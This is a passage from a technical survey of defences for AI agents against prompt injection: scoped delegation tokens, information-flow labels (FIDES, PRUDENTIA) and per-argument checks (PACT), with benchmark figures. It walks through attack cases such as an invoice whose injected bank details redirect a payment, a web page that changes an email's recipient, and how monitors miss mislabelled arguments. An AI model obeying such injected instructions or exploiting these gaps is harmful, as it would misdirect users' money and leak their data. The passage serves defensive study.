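To make this check possible, the client has to name the intended server when it asks for a token, and the authorization server records that name as the token's audience. Without an audience, an attacker who takes over one tool can reuse tokens sent to that tool at any other service that accepts them. When an MCP server forwards a token to another service, that service may assume the MCP server has already checked it. The service's logs may also show a different party from the server that sent the request.

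Separate tokens keep each service's authority apart, but they don't by themselves carry the user's identity to the next service. If the MCP server calls the storage company with its own broad token, it has to enforce each user's limits itself. Dantuluri and Sundi note that MCP doesn't require authority to shrink when one agent delegates to another, and doesn't record the chain of agents.

Authorization is also optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under its specification, servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output, as programs on the user's own computer often do, should take their credentials from their environment instead. This is convenient, but it again relies on ambient authority.

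### One request through two agents and a tool

Suppose a manager asks an orchestrator agent to summarise September's invoices. The orchestrator gives the reading to a finance agent, which calls an invoice tool, and the tool fetches the documents from an archive run by another company. In a system that narrows authority at each step, the tokens might look like this:

| Token held by | Acting for the manager | What it permits | Accepted by |
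|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Read invoices, delegate, reply to the manager | The company's agents and tools |
| Finance agent | Finance agent, through the orchestrator | Read September's invoices | Invoice tool |
| Invoice tool | Invoice tool, through both agents | Read September's invoices | Archive |

One invoice contains the sentence "pay this bill immediately", and the finance agent calls a payment tool. The payment tool rejects the call because the agent's token is for the invoice tool and permits only reading. In the similar case described at the start, the orchestrator left out the read-only limit when it passed on the task. Here it can't, because the software that issues or checks the finance agent's token enforces the limit.

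*DelegateGuard* defines what it means for a child's grant to be narrower than its parent's. Each grant has a purpose $p$, a set of data labels $L$, a set of operations $O$, a set of permitted destinations $S$ and a number $d$ that limits further delegation. For a child $c$ and a parent $q$, the system requires

$$p_c \preceq p_q, \quad L_c \subseteq L_q, \quad O_c \subseteq O_q, \quad S_c \subseteq S_q, \quad d_c < d_q$$

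where $p_c \preceq p_q$ means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or a part of it. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it. If the manager cancels the summary while the finance agent is waiting in a queue, the finance agent's later requests fail.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also uses signed tokens, but a child's token must have the same action and resource as its parent's. Only the number of calls, the lifetime and the remaining depth can shrink. An orchestrator with a token for all invoices therefore couldn't limit the finance agent to September's unless the policy already treated those as a separate resource. Each token works only for one agent in one session, so an agent can't use a token that belongs to someone else's task.

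### What the 2026 studies measured

*DelegateGuard* tests its system on five purpose-built office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code, each with a single legitimate destination for its data. The tests include 45 attacks and a harmless counterpart to each. The system blocked every attack and allowed every harmless action, but the paper describes this as a check that the code matches its specification, because each attack required an action that the grant ruled out.

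The tests with language models better show why an outside check is necessary. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the system and in 9 with it, and the agents finished their task in all 45 harmless runs.

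In a related test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations prevented leaks as well as *DelegateGuard* did. But *DelegateGuard* blocked ten other cases that the list allowed. In five, an agent tried to act after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

The result also depends heavily on the first grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15, which tried to act after a cancellation, failed. Some grants that were too narrow, such as one that left out the permission to send data, blocked all the harmless actions.

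Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their system with larger models on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark mentioned earlier, and on InjecAgent, a similar one. These are their results:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
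| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without any attack, the system reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so an unknown part of each difference is due to chance. The researchers also wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from the benchmark's tool and task descriptions. They finalized the policies before the tests, but a company can't read its users' future tasks when it writes its own.

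These benchmarks have one agent and no delegation, so they mostly measure checks on individual tool calls. There is much less evidence on delegation. The researchers tested it in two small scenarios of their own, and the system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or use it in another session.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a narrower token at each step and ties it to the receiving program's identity. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controls a subagent, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The subagent could perform 1.5 of them on average with the broker and all 8,100 without it, because the comparison system was set up to give every subagent a token for everything. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers had expected, it accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim's program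 identity.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured the effects of signatures and permission checks separately. In their pipeline, a validator agent approved tasks and an executor carried them out on a database of emails. In the main attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything. Without defences, the executor carried out all the unsafe tasks. With signed approvals and a separate list of permitted actions, it carried out none, although the validator was still compromised.

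The researchers then removed each defence in turn while the attacker had the signing key. The list alone stopped every unsafe task. Signatures alone stopped none, because the attacker could sign anything, though they would have been harder to get around without the key. The researchers ran this comparison only once, on 60 tasks. The list matched the correct answers for all 60, and few real policies would be that accurate.

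### When every token is valid

Now suppose the manager asks the orchestrator to pay one invoice. The orchestrator gives the finance agent a token for a single payment. The invoice is genuine, but someone has added a notice that the supplier has changed banks, with the attacker's account number. The finance agent sends the money to that account.

The payment service can confirm that the manager started the task, that each agent received its authority from the one before, and that the token permits one payment and hasn't expired. The chain records how authority passed from the manager to the finance agent, but not that the account number came from a stranger. Unless the manager's grant specified the account, the payment service has nothing to compare the number with.

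Data can leak in the same way. All nine leaks that remained in *DelegateGuard*'s test with Qwen2.5-7B came from the code-review workflow, whose agent was supposed to post comments that outsiders could read. An attacker got the agent to put confidential details of a security flaw in a comment. The paper proves that no system can prevent this if it checks only who is acting, for what purpose, and which kinds of data go where. Such a system can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing the secret, so it has to allow both or block both.

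The researchers also tried a filter that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak in a set of 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five harmless tasks, because those tasks legitimately sent confidential data to the user or to an internal record.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require the agent to declare a purpose for each call, such as paying a bill. The declaration can't establish what the user meant, because the model writes it and an injected instruction can lead the model to declare the expected purpose. Their system therefore also checks whether sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or values from fields it hadn't marked as untrusted.

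Another option is to ask the user to confirm the action. In Biometric Update, Vuppala recommends that a confirmation cover one action on one resource and expire if nobody uses it. For risky actions it should require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical security key, because a record of approval is meaningless if the agent can press the approval button itself. For the invoice, the manager would see the amount and the account number before approving. But a manager who doesn't know the supplier's real account number may well approve the attacker's, and the payment service would then receive a valid confirmation along with the valid token.

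## How an AI agent can track the trustworthiness of its data

Information-flow control would record where the account number in the invoice example came from, which the tokens did not. The software around the model labels each piece of data by its source, combines the labels when the agent combines the data, and checks the labels before the agent acts.

Detectors and model training can't guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker can keep changing the malicious text until some version gets through. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues in which attacks on a combination of two training methods succeeded 100% of the time, and 12 other defences failed about as easily. Information-flow control doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

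### Labels and the rule for combining them

An integrity label says how far the system trusts the sources of some data. The simplest scheme has two values, trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label says who may read the data, for example as a list of people. If an agent produces data $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ is the join of the other two:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. Suppose an agent summarises two documents. One is trusted, and A, B and C may read it. The other is untrusted, and B, C and D may read it. The summary gets these labels:

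$$\text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted} = \text{untrusted}$$

$$\{A, B, C\} \sqcup \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}$$

The summary is untrusted because the untrusted document could have affected any part of it. A is not allowed to read the summary because it could contain something from the second document, and D is not allowed to read it because it could contain something from the first.

A language model's output can depend on anything in its context, which is all the text it reads before producing that output. So the safe choice is to label the output with the join of all the labels in the context. One untrusted email then makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, as with full provenance tracking.

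### An email task in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets an agent use untrusted data while keeping most of it out of the main model's context. Suppose a user asks the agent to read the top three emails in the mailbox and, if one requests a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar.

An ordinary agent would read the emails and then create the event. But by then its context would be untrusted, so a rule that only trusted decisions may change the calendar would block the call. In FIDES, the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, does this instead (in simplified notation):

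```
1. read_emails(number=3)                              -> #emails
2. query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", #emails,
             answer = yes or no)                      -> #answer
3. inspect(#answer)                                   -> yes
4. query_llm("Extract the event details", #emails,
             answer = event details)                  -> #event
5. set_event(#event)
```

In step 1, the email tool returns its results with labels, and it can label each field separately. The body of an email might be untrusted while a timestamp that the mail server added is trusted. FIDES leaves a field visible to the planner if adding it would not make the context's label more restrictive. It stores the other fields in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The context started out trusted because the user's request was, and it stays trusted.

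In step 2, the planner needs information from the emails, so it sends a question to a second model. This model can read the emails but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it send or delete anything. The planner also specifies the form of the answer, and constrained decoding enforces it by letting the model produce only tokens that fit. The answer comes from untrusted emails, so FIDES stores it in a variable too.

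The planner looks at the answer in step 3. Its context now contains untrusted data, but only a yes or a no. FIDES can record the data's type as well as its source in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no and still reject untrusted free text.

In step 4, the second model extracts the date, time and participants, which the planner never receives. In step 5, the planner passes the variable to the calendar tool. FIDES replaces the variable with its contents, checks the labels on the call against the policy, and runs the tool if the policy allows the call.

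The second model comes from Simon Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, which hides untrusted data from the model that has the tools. In the alternative from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the second model may also call tools, but labels restrict those calls once that model has read untrusted data.

An attacker still has some influence, because a stranger's email can cause the agent to create an event and can determine what the event contains. The user asked for this behavior, but it is also the branch attack from the formal account, with the yes-or-no answer in place of the attacker's `flag`. An email could also instruct the second model to return an empty summary. The labels also don't show how many answers the planner has read. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the planner has the same label after twenty answers as after one. However, the planner writes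 the questions, so it is harder for an attacker to steer it through these answers than through free text.

### Trusted action and permitted flow

FIDES uses two basic policies, which Kolluri and colleagues call trusted action and permitted flow. Trusted action allows a tool call only if the planner's context was trusted when it decided to make the call. A developer can apply this policy to any call with consequences, such as a payment or a password change.

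Permitted flow applies to calls that send data somewhere. It allows the call only if every recipient may already read the data. If $S$ is the set of people who may read the data and $R$ is the set of recipients, the policy requires

$$R \subseteq S$$

Suppose an email tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address, and the planner has read this text. The trusted action policy blocks the call because the context is untrusted. The permitted flow policy blocks it because the outsider isn't allowed to read the message.

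Most tools that send messages only have to satisfy one of the two policies. A user can tell the agent to share a confidential file with someone new, because the request makes the decision trusted. An agent that has read untrusted text can still write to people who already had access to the information. Permitted flow alone doesn't stop prompt injection, since an attacker could still make the agent send an unwanted message, but it limits who can learn something from that message.

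Permitted flow can also prevent accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's, so after the agent reads both, only Alex may read what it writes. The agent therefore needs approval to answer Marco. It wouldn't need approval if Priya had copied Marco on her email.

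FIDES's policies are meant to ensure explicit secrecy, a property that covers the data that calls carry but not what someone can infer from which calls the agent makes. If an agent searches the web after reading a confidential report, for example, a website's owner may see the visit and guess the reason. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because preventing such inferences would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action once the agent had read something confidential.

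### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker tries to make the agent do something else. Each user task runs with every injection task from the same setting. The benchmark checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

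Costa and colleagues tested agents with an attack that names the tools the attacker wants the agent to call. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. A tool filter, which removes tools the task doesn't seem to need, reduced this to 20. FIDES, which hides data in variables, allowed 21 attacks with its policy checks off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also allowed none with the same checks, so the security came from the checks. Hiding data in variables let the agent finish more tasks while the checks were on.

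This table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed without any attack:

| Setting | GPT-4o, ordinary agent, no checks | GPT-4o, ordinary agent with checks | GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | o1, ordinary agent, no checks | o1, ordinary agent with checks | o1, FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
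| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and about 16 points higher with o1, a model trained to reason before answering. But FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, with rates of 50% against 84% with GPT-4o and 61% against 84% with o1. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent with o1, but that comparison had the checks switched off, so it measures only how much the variables reduce task completion and leaves out the effect of the checks.

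The travel results were worse than the ordinary agent's because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly, while the checks hardly affected the ordinary agent. The checks had little effect because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaked.

The finding that no attacks succeeded needs qualification. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place an attack could appear, which a company labelling its own data couldn't count on. The researchers also excluded attacks that changed only the agent's wording, such as one that made it recommend a particular place to visit. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after checking them by hand. In some such cases, the benchmark had counted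 a tool call that the policy had blocked.

The tests also used a weaker form of trusted action that ignored the labels on a call's arguments. An agent could decide to pay an invoice while its context was trusted and then fill in the account number from a hidden variable, so the payment could still use bank details that a stranger had changed. FIDES can also set requirements for individual arguments, such as a trusted recipient for a message with untrusted text. The tests left out constrained answers, like the yes or no in the calendar example, because the researchers found them unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks.

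Each AgentDojo user task is a single request. *SPA* (2026) includes an extended version with several requests in a row, in which an agent may reuse results from earlier requests.

### What the agent loses by reading untrusted text

The main drawback of this design is that once the planner reads untrusted text, every policy that requires a trusted context blocks its later actions. Variables help only when the planner can do its job without seeing the text. It can forward an email using only the variable's name, and it can have the second model write a summary to send. But if a user asks the agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list, the planner has to read them before it can choose any tools.

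Costa and colleagues call tasks like this data dependent. They make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES usually fails these tasks by design, because reading the file puts untrusted text in the context and FIDES then blocks the payment. It can't distinguish a genuine bill from a malicious one, since both come from the same kind of source.

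Hiding data from the planner can also lead to bad guesses. In one banking task, the user wants the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the transactions' amounts and dates but not their descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the change broke no policy.

One way to reduce this drawback is to assign labels less cautiously. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Shoaib Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced a model's answer and generates the answer again from those alone. If the untrusted message made no difference, the new answer can be trusted. This requires a reliable way to identify the influential messages. Another option is to ask the user.

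### PRUDENTIA and the number of approvals

Many agents already ask people to approve consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FIDES, argue that this made earlier comparisons unfair to information-flow control. Researchers had tested protected agents without human help and compared them with unprotected agents that, in practice, would need a person to approve every important step. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how often each agent would need approval.

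If $v_i$ is the number of tool calls in task $i$ that fail the policy check, then each of those calls needs one approval. The total number of approvals, which the paper calls the human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of $v_i$ over the tasks that the agent completes. A second measure is the share of all $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : \text{task } i \text{ is complete and } v_i \le k \,\}\big|$$

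TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes by itself. The ordinary agent has no labels, so it needs approval for every call with consequences.

PRUDENTIA adds three things to FIDES. It tells the planner which policy applies to each tool and whether the planner's context is currently trusted. Before revealing a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. The planner can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which makes them trusted.

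Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, and each item needs a tool call that requires a trusted context. If the planner reads the email without the user's endorsement, its context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the planner can complete all ten items without asking again. When the planner only needs to show the user some text, asking for endorsement would interrupt the user unnecessarily, so the planner can read the text without it, even though its context becomes untrusted.

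Endorsement requires fewer approvals, but if the user overlooks a malicious item in the list, the agent can carry it out without another check. Ten separate approvals would give the user more chances to notice, although people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading carefully. For confidential documents, PRUDENTIA asks the user to approve each call that would share the data. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation, so users can't lift a document's confidentiality restrictions in one step.

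OpenAI has since superseded GPT-4o and o1. Kolluri and colleagues ran FIDES and PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo with newer models as well, up to GPT-5, which OpenAI has also superseded. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the approvals are totals for the whole benchmark:

| Model | Approvals, ordinary agent | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, PRUDENTIA | TCR@0, ordinary agent | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, PRUDENTIA |
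|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA did best with GPT-5, completing 72.7% of tasks without help. With unlimited approvals, it completed 80.0%, compared with 78.9% for FIDES and 72.3% for the ordinary agent. Kolluri and colleagues write that PRUDENTIA consistently needs fewer approvals than the other agents, but their GPT-4o results contradict this, because FIDES needed a third as many approvals with that model and completed more tasks on its own. PRUDENTIA seems to depend on a model that can plan around the policies, and the researchers focus on reasoning models for this reason.

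No users took part in these runs. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every call needed to complete a harmless task and reject calls caused by an attack. The runs therefore show how much work the agents can do without help, not whether people would catch attacks.

PRUDENTIA is also slower and more expensive. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost about 0.4 cents for an ordinary agent with checks, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA averaged 7.9 turns per banking task, while FIDES averaged 3.4. The researchers had not yet tried to reduce the expense or the number of turns.

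### Tests in a web browser

WASP tests web-browsing agents on simulated versions of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and an attacker has hidden instructions in a post or a GitLab issue. The test includes 84 combinations of user task and attack.

Kolluri and colleagues marked everything users had written on these sites as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. PRUDENTIA hid the untrusted text in variables. The agent could scroll freely, but it needed a trusted context to click, type or open another page.

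An attack counted as successful if it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker didn't get what they wanted. Depending on the model, 14.6% to 29.2% of attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded on GitLab, and 36.1% to 61.1% succeeded on Reddit. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. With all four models, PRUDENTIA completed at least as many user tasks as the ordinary agent, because the hidden instructions couldn't divert it. With o3-mini on Reddit, for example, it completed 58.3% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary agent.

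These tasks suit this design unusually well because an agent can upvote a post without understanding it, so it never needs to reveal a variable. FIDES got similar results for the same reason. Asking the agent to answer a question in the post would create the same problem as the to-do list.

### What both systems have to trust

FIDES and PRUDENTIA both trust the user, the planner's model and the tools, including the tool descriptions the planner reads. They assume attackers can control only outside data, so if someone puts malicious instructions in a tool's description, the planner reads them as trusted text. The systems also don't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as paying the wrong person because the model misunderstood the request.

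Because FIDES trusts the user, it also doesn't by itself stop the employee who asks for everyone's salaries. It normally checks tool calls but not answers to the user, though a developer can add a check on answers.

Both systems also need accurate labels and policies. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system might treat a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has checked it. This would let the agent do more, but the guarantee would depend on the detector.

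### Labels in released software

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have begun to include such labels in their products. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's software for building agents. In the announcement's example, an agent sorts bug reports. One report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but the file's private label then applies to the agent's whole context. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

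If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the framework treats them as trusted and public. A single omission can therefore let an attacker's text through as if it came from the developer. Microsoft says it is considering a stricter default.

GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol can also label its results. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, can check these labels if the user turns on an experimental setting. According to Microsoft, the assistant's checks cover only some of the server's tools and no other servers. The server labels content from private repositories (project folders with restricted access) as trusted, even if that content is a stranger's bug report that an employee copied there.

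GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a different use of labels in a tool for running agents on software projects. The tool removes less trusted content before the agent reads it, so the agent keeps all its permissions. The trust levels, from highest to lowest, are merged, approved, unapproved, none and blocked. Code that a project has accepted counts as merged, and comments by the project's members count as approved. By default, GitHub sets a minimum of "approved" for public repositories and no minimum for private ones.

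This would hide most newcomers' bug reports from an agent whose job is to read them. Maintainers can lower the minimum, or they can endorse a single report by adding a label or, if they turn on an optional setting, a thumbs-up. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments count as approved. GitHub also tracks which data came from private repositories but doesn't yet use this to stop an agent from copying private data into a public project.

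## How checks on single arguments separate content from commands

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The agent reads the page and calls `send_email(recipient, body)`. The page has to influence the body, because the user asked for a summary of it, but it should not determine the recipient. If the page contains a hidden instruction to send the email to leak@evil.com instead, and the agent obeys, the runtime still receives a well-formed call to the same tool.

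When a tool call sends a message, the recipient is an authority-bearing argument. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) uses this term for an argument whose value can change who receives something, which resource a call reaches or what the call has authority to do. File paths, account numbers and shell commands are other examples. The message body is a content argument, which only carries what the call sends. In Hardy's story, the name of the output file was authority-bearing and the customer's source code was content.

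### Why one verdict on the whole call fails

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that a check on the whole call can't handle both emails correctly. They define a flat monitor as one that gives each tool a single label, high or low, and makes one decision about each call. It allows every call to a low tool. It blocks a call to a high tool if any argument falls below a fixed level of trust, which is the same as saying

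$$\min_i \tau(v_i) < \tau_{\text{High}}$$

where $\tau(v_i)$ is the trust level of argument $v_i$. In the honest email, the recipient came from the user and the body came from the page. In the hostile email, both came from the page. The lowest trust level in each call is the page's, so the monitor has to treat them the same way. If it blocks them, the boss doesn't get the summary, and if it allows them, the attacker does.

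Their separation theorem states that in some settings, checks on single arguments allow every honest call and block every call in which an untrusted source fills an authority-bearing argument, while any flat monitor either blocks an honest call or allows an attack. The two emails prove this because the theorem requires only one example of such a setting.

The theorem doesn't show how common such calls are, and it applies only to monitors that don't account for what each argument is for. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as a system that checks whole calls, although FIDES can also set requirements for single arguments. A developer could avoid the problem in this example by giving the agent a tool that can only write to the boss, so that the page can't change the recipient.

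### How PACT checks a call

PACT, the system that Fan and colleagues built, gives each tool a contract with a role and a minimum trust level for every argument. It has four trust levels. From highest to lowest, they are TRUSTED, for constants from the agent's own software; USER, for what the user wrote; TOOL_OUTPUT, for results from internal tools; and EXTERNAL, for web pages, emails, files and outside services. The default requirements are as follows:

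| Role | Examples | Minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | USER |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access token | TRUSTED |
| Content | Message body, summary | EXTERNAL |
| Selector | Object identifier, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Setting that lets a call overwrite a file | A cautious default |

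Every value has a provenance tag with three parts: the set of sources that contributed to it ($O$), its trust level ($\tau$), and any obligations that still apply to it ($B$), meaning checks that must happen before a tool uses it. When the agent combines values $x$ and $y$ into a new value $z$, PACT works out each part of the new tag separately:

$$O(z) = O(x) \cup O(y)$$

$$\tau(z) = \min(\tau(x), \tau(y))$$

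$$B(z) = B(x) \cup B(y)$$

The result keeps all the sources and obligations but takes the lower trust level, so a summary based on the user's request and a web page is EXTERNAL.

Just before a tool runs, PACT tests every argument against the contract:

$$\tau(v_i) \ge \tau_i^{\min}, \qquad O(v_i) \cap F_i = \emptyset, \qquad B(v_i) \cup R_i \subseteq \text{Discharged}$$

Here $F_i$ is a set of forbidden sources and $R_i$ is a set of obligations that the contract adds. In words, the value must be trusted enough, none of its sources may be forbidden, and the system must have met every obligation. The two emails have no obligations or forbidden sources, so only the trust levels matter:

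| Email | Argument | Sources | Trust | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Recipient: boss@company.com | User | USER | USER | Passes |
| Honest | Body: the summary | User, web page | EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL | Passes |
| Hostile | Recipient: leak@evil.com | Web page | EXTERNAL | USER | Fails |
| Hostile | Body: the summary | User, web page | EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL | Passes |

PACT sends the honest email and blocks the hostile one because of its recipient.

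The list of forbidden sources matters when a value passes through several tools. If an internal tool reformats text from a web page, the tool's output may count as TOOL_OUTPUT, which ranks above EXTERNAL. But the page is still among the output's sources, so a contract for changing a server's configuration can reject the text.

PACT also has a form of endorsement. A trusted procedure, such as a confirmation step, can issue a certificate that lets a value pass a check it would otherwise fail. The certificate applies only to particular roles and doesn't erase the value's sources.

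### Tests with correct labels

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule in 17 scenarios with correct provenance labels supplied in advance. PACT allowed all nine honest actions and blocked all eight attacks. They compared it with simplified versions of FIDES and of CaMeL, a 2025 design that separates the planning model from the processing of untrusted tool results. The simplified FIDES blocked three honest actions and missed five attacks, while the simplified CaMeL blocked six honest actions and missed no attacks.

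The researchers wrote the scenarios to include calls with both trusted and untrusted arguments, so these results mostly confirm that the program follows the theorem. PACT also made no mistakes on 50 more scenarios or on 30 cases they generated after fixing the contracts.

Other controlled tests show what each part of PACT contributes. PACT allowed only 8.3% of honest actions when it treated each call as a single unit, 58.3% when it applied one trust threshold to all of a tool's arguments, and 100% when it used separate roles. All three versions blocked every attack. In another test, PACT blocked only 80% of attacks when it stopped tracking sources from one step to the next.

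### What changes when software assigns the labels

In a working agent, PACT has to infer these labels. It uses the tool's description to infer each argument's role, so `recipient` becomes a target and `summary` becomes content. To find where a value came from, it searches the user's request and earlier tool results for the same text, then for recognisably altered versions of it. If an authority-bearing value still has no clear source, PACT assigns it low trust. A language model classifies the other unclear cases.

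Fan and colleagues ran this automatic version on the AgentDojo benchmark with 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | PACT | Attacks stopped, no defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
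| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text gives 96.3% instead of 100% for PACT with Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, which would mean that one attack succeeded.

PACT clearly completed more tasks than CaMeL, by 7 to 16 percentage points, but the evidence on security is weak. The undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks, so PACT had at most three left to stop with any model. Even a system that let through one attack in ten would have some chance of stopping all 27. FIDES stopped no more attacks than the undefended agents in these runs. Its designers had reported no successful attacks with its checks on, so Fan and colleagues probably used a weaker configuration. In a larger and more informative test on InjecAgent, PACT and CaMeL both blocked all 1,598 attack calls.

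On 20 real tools for the Model Context Protocol, PACT's automatic labelling was 87.1% accurate for roles and 77.4% accurate for provenance. The formal guarantee assumes that the contracts are correct and that no value has a higher trust level than it should. More than a fifth of the provenance labels were wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover the automatic system as a whole, even though the final check still works as proved.

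If PACT gives the boss's address too little trust, it blocks an email the user wanted to send, but if it gives text from a web page too much trust, whoever wrote the page can choose the recipient. Fan and colleagues consider excessive trust in tool results the most important remaining failure, because PACT's other checks don't compensate for it.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do. PACT still blocked 88% of attacks when the researchers changed half of all role labels at random, but only 40% when they labelled every target as content. An attacker can look for a tool whose recipient PACT always misclassifies and use it repeatedly. Such mistakes are plausible because names like `query` and `path` have different meanings in different tools. Ameur and colleagues tried to infer roles for 150 arguments from third-party tools and missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing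 ones.

Correct labels don't stop every attack either. Like the explicit-only tracking in the formal account, PACT tracks where values came from but not what led the agent to make the call. Suppose the user writes "send this to boss@company.com, not to press@company.com", and text on the web page leads the agent to use the press address. PACT's matching rule labels that address USER because it appears in the user's request, so it passes. PACT also doesn't cover harmful text in a content argument, or attacks that make the agent choose a dangerous tool whose arguments are all trusted.

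### How SARA separates suggestions from permission

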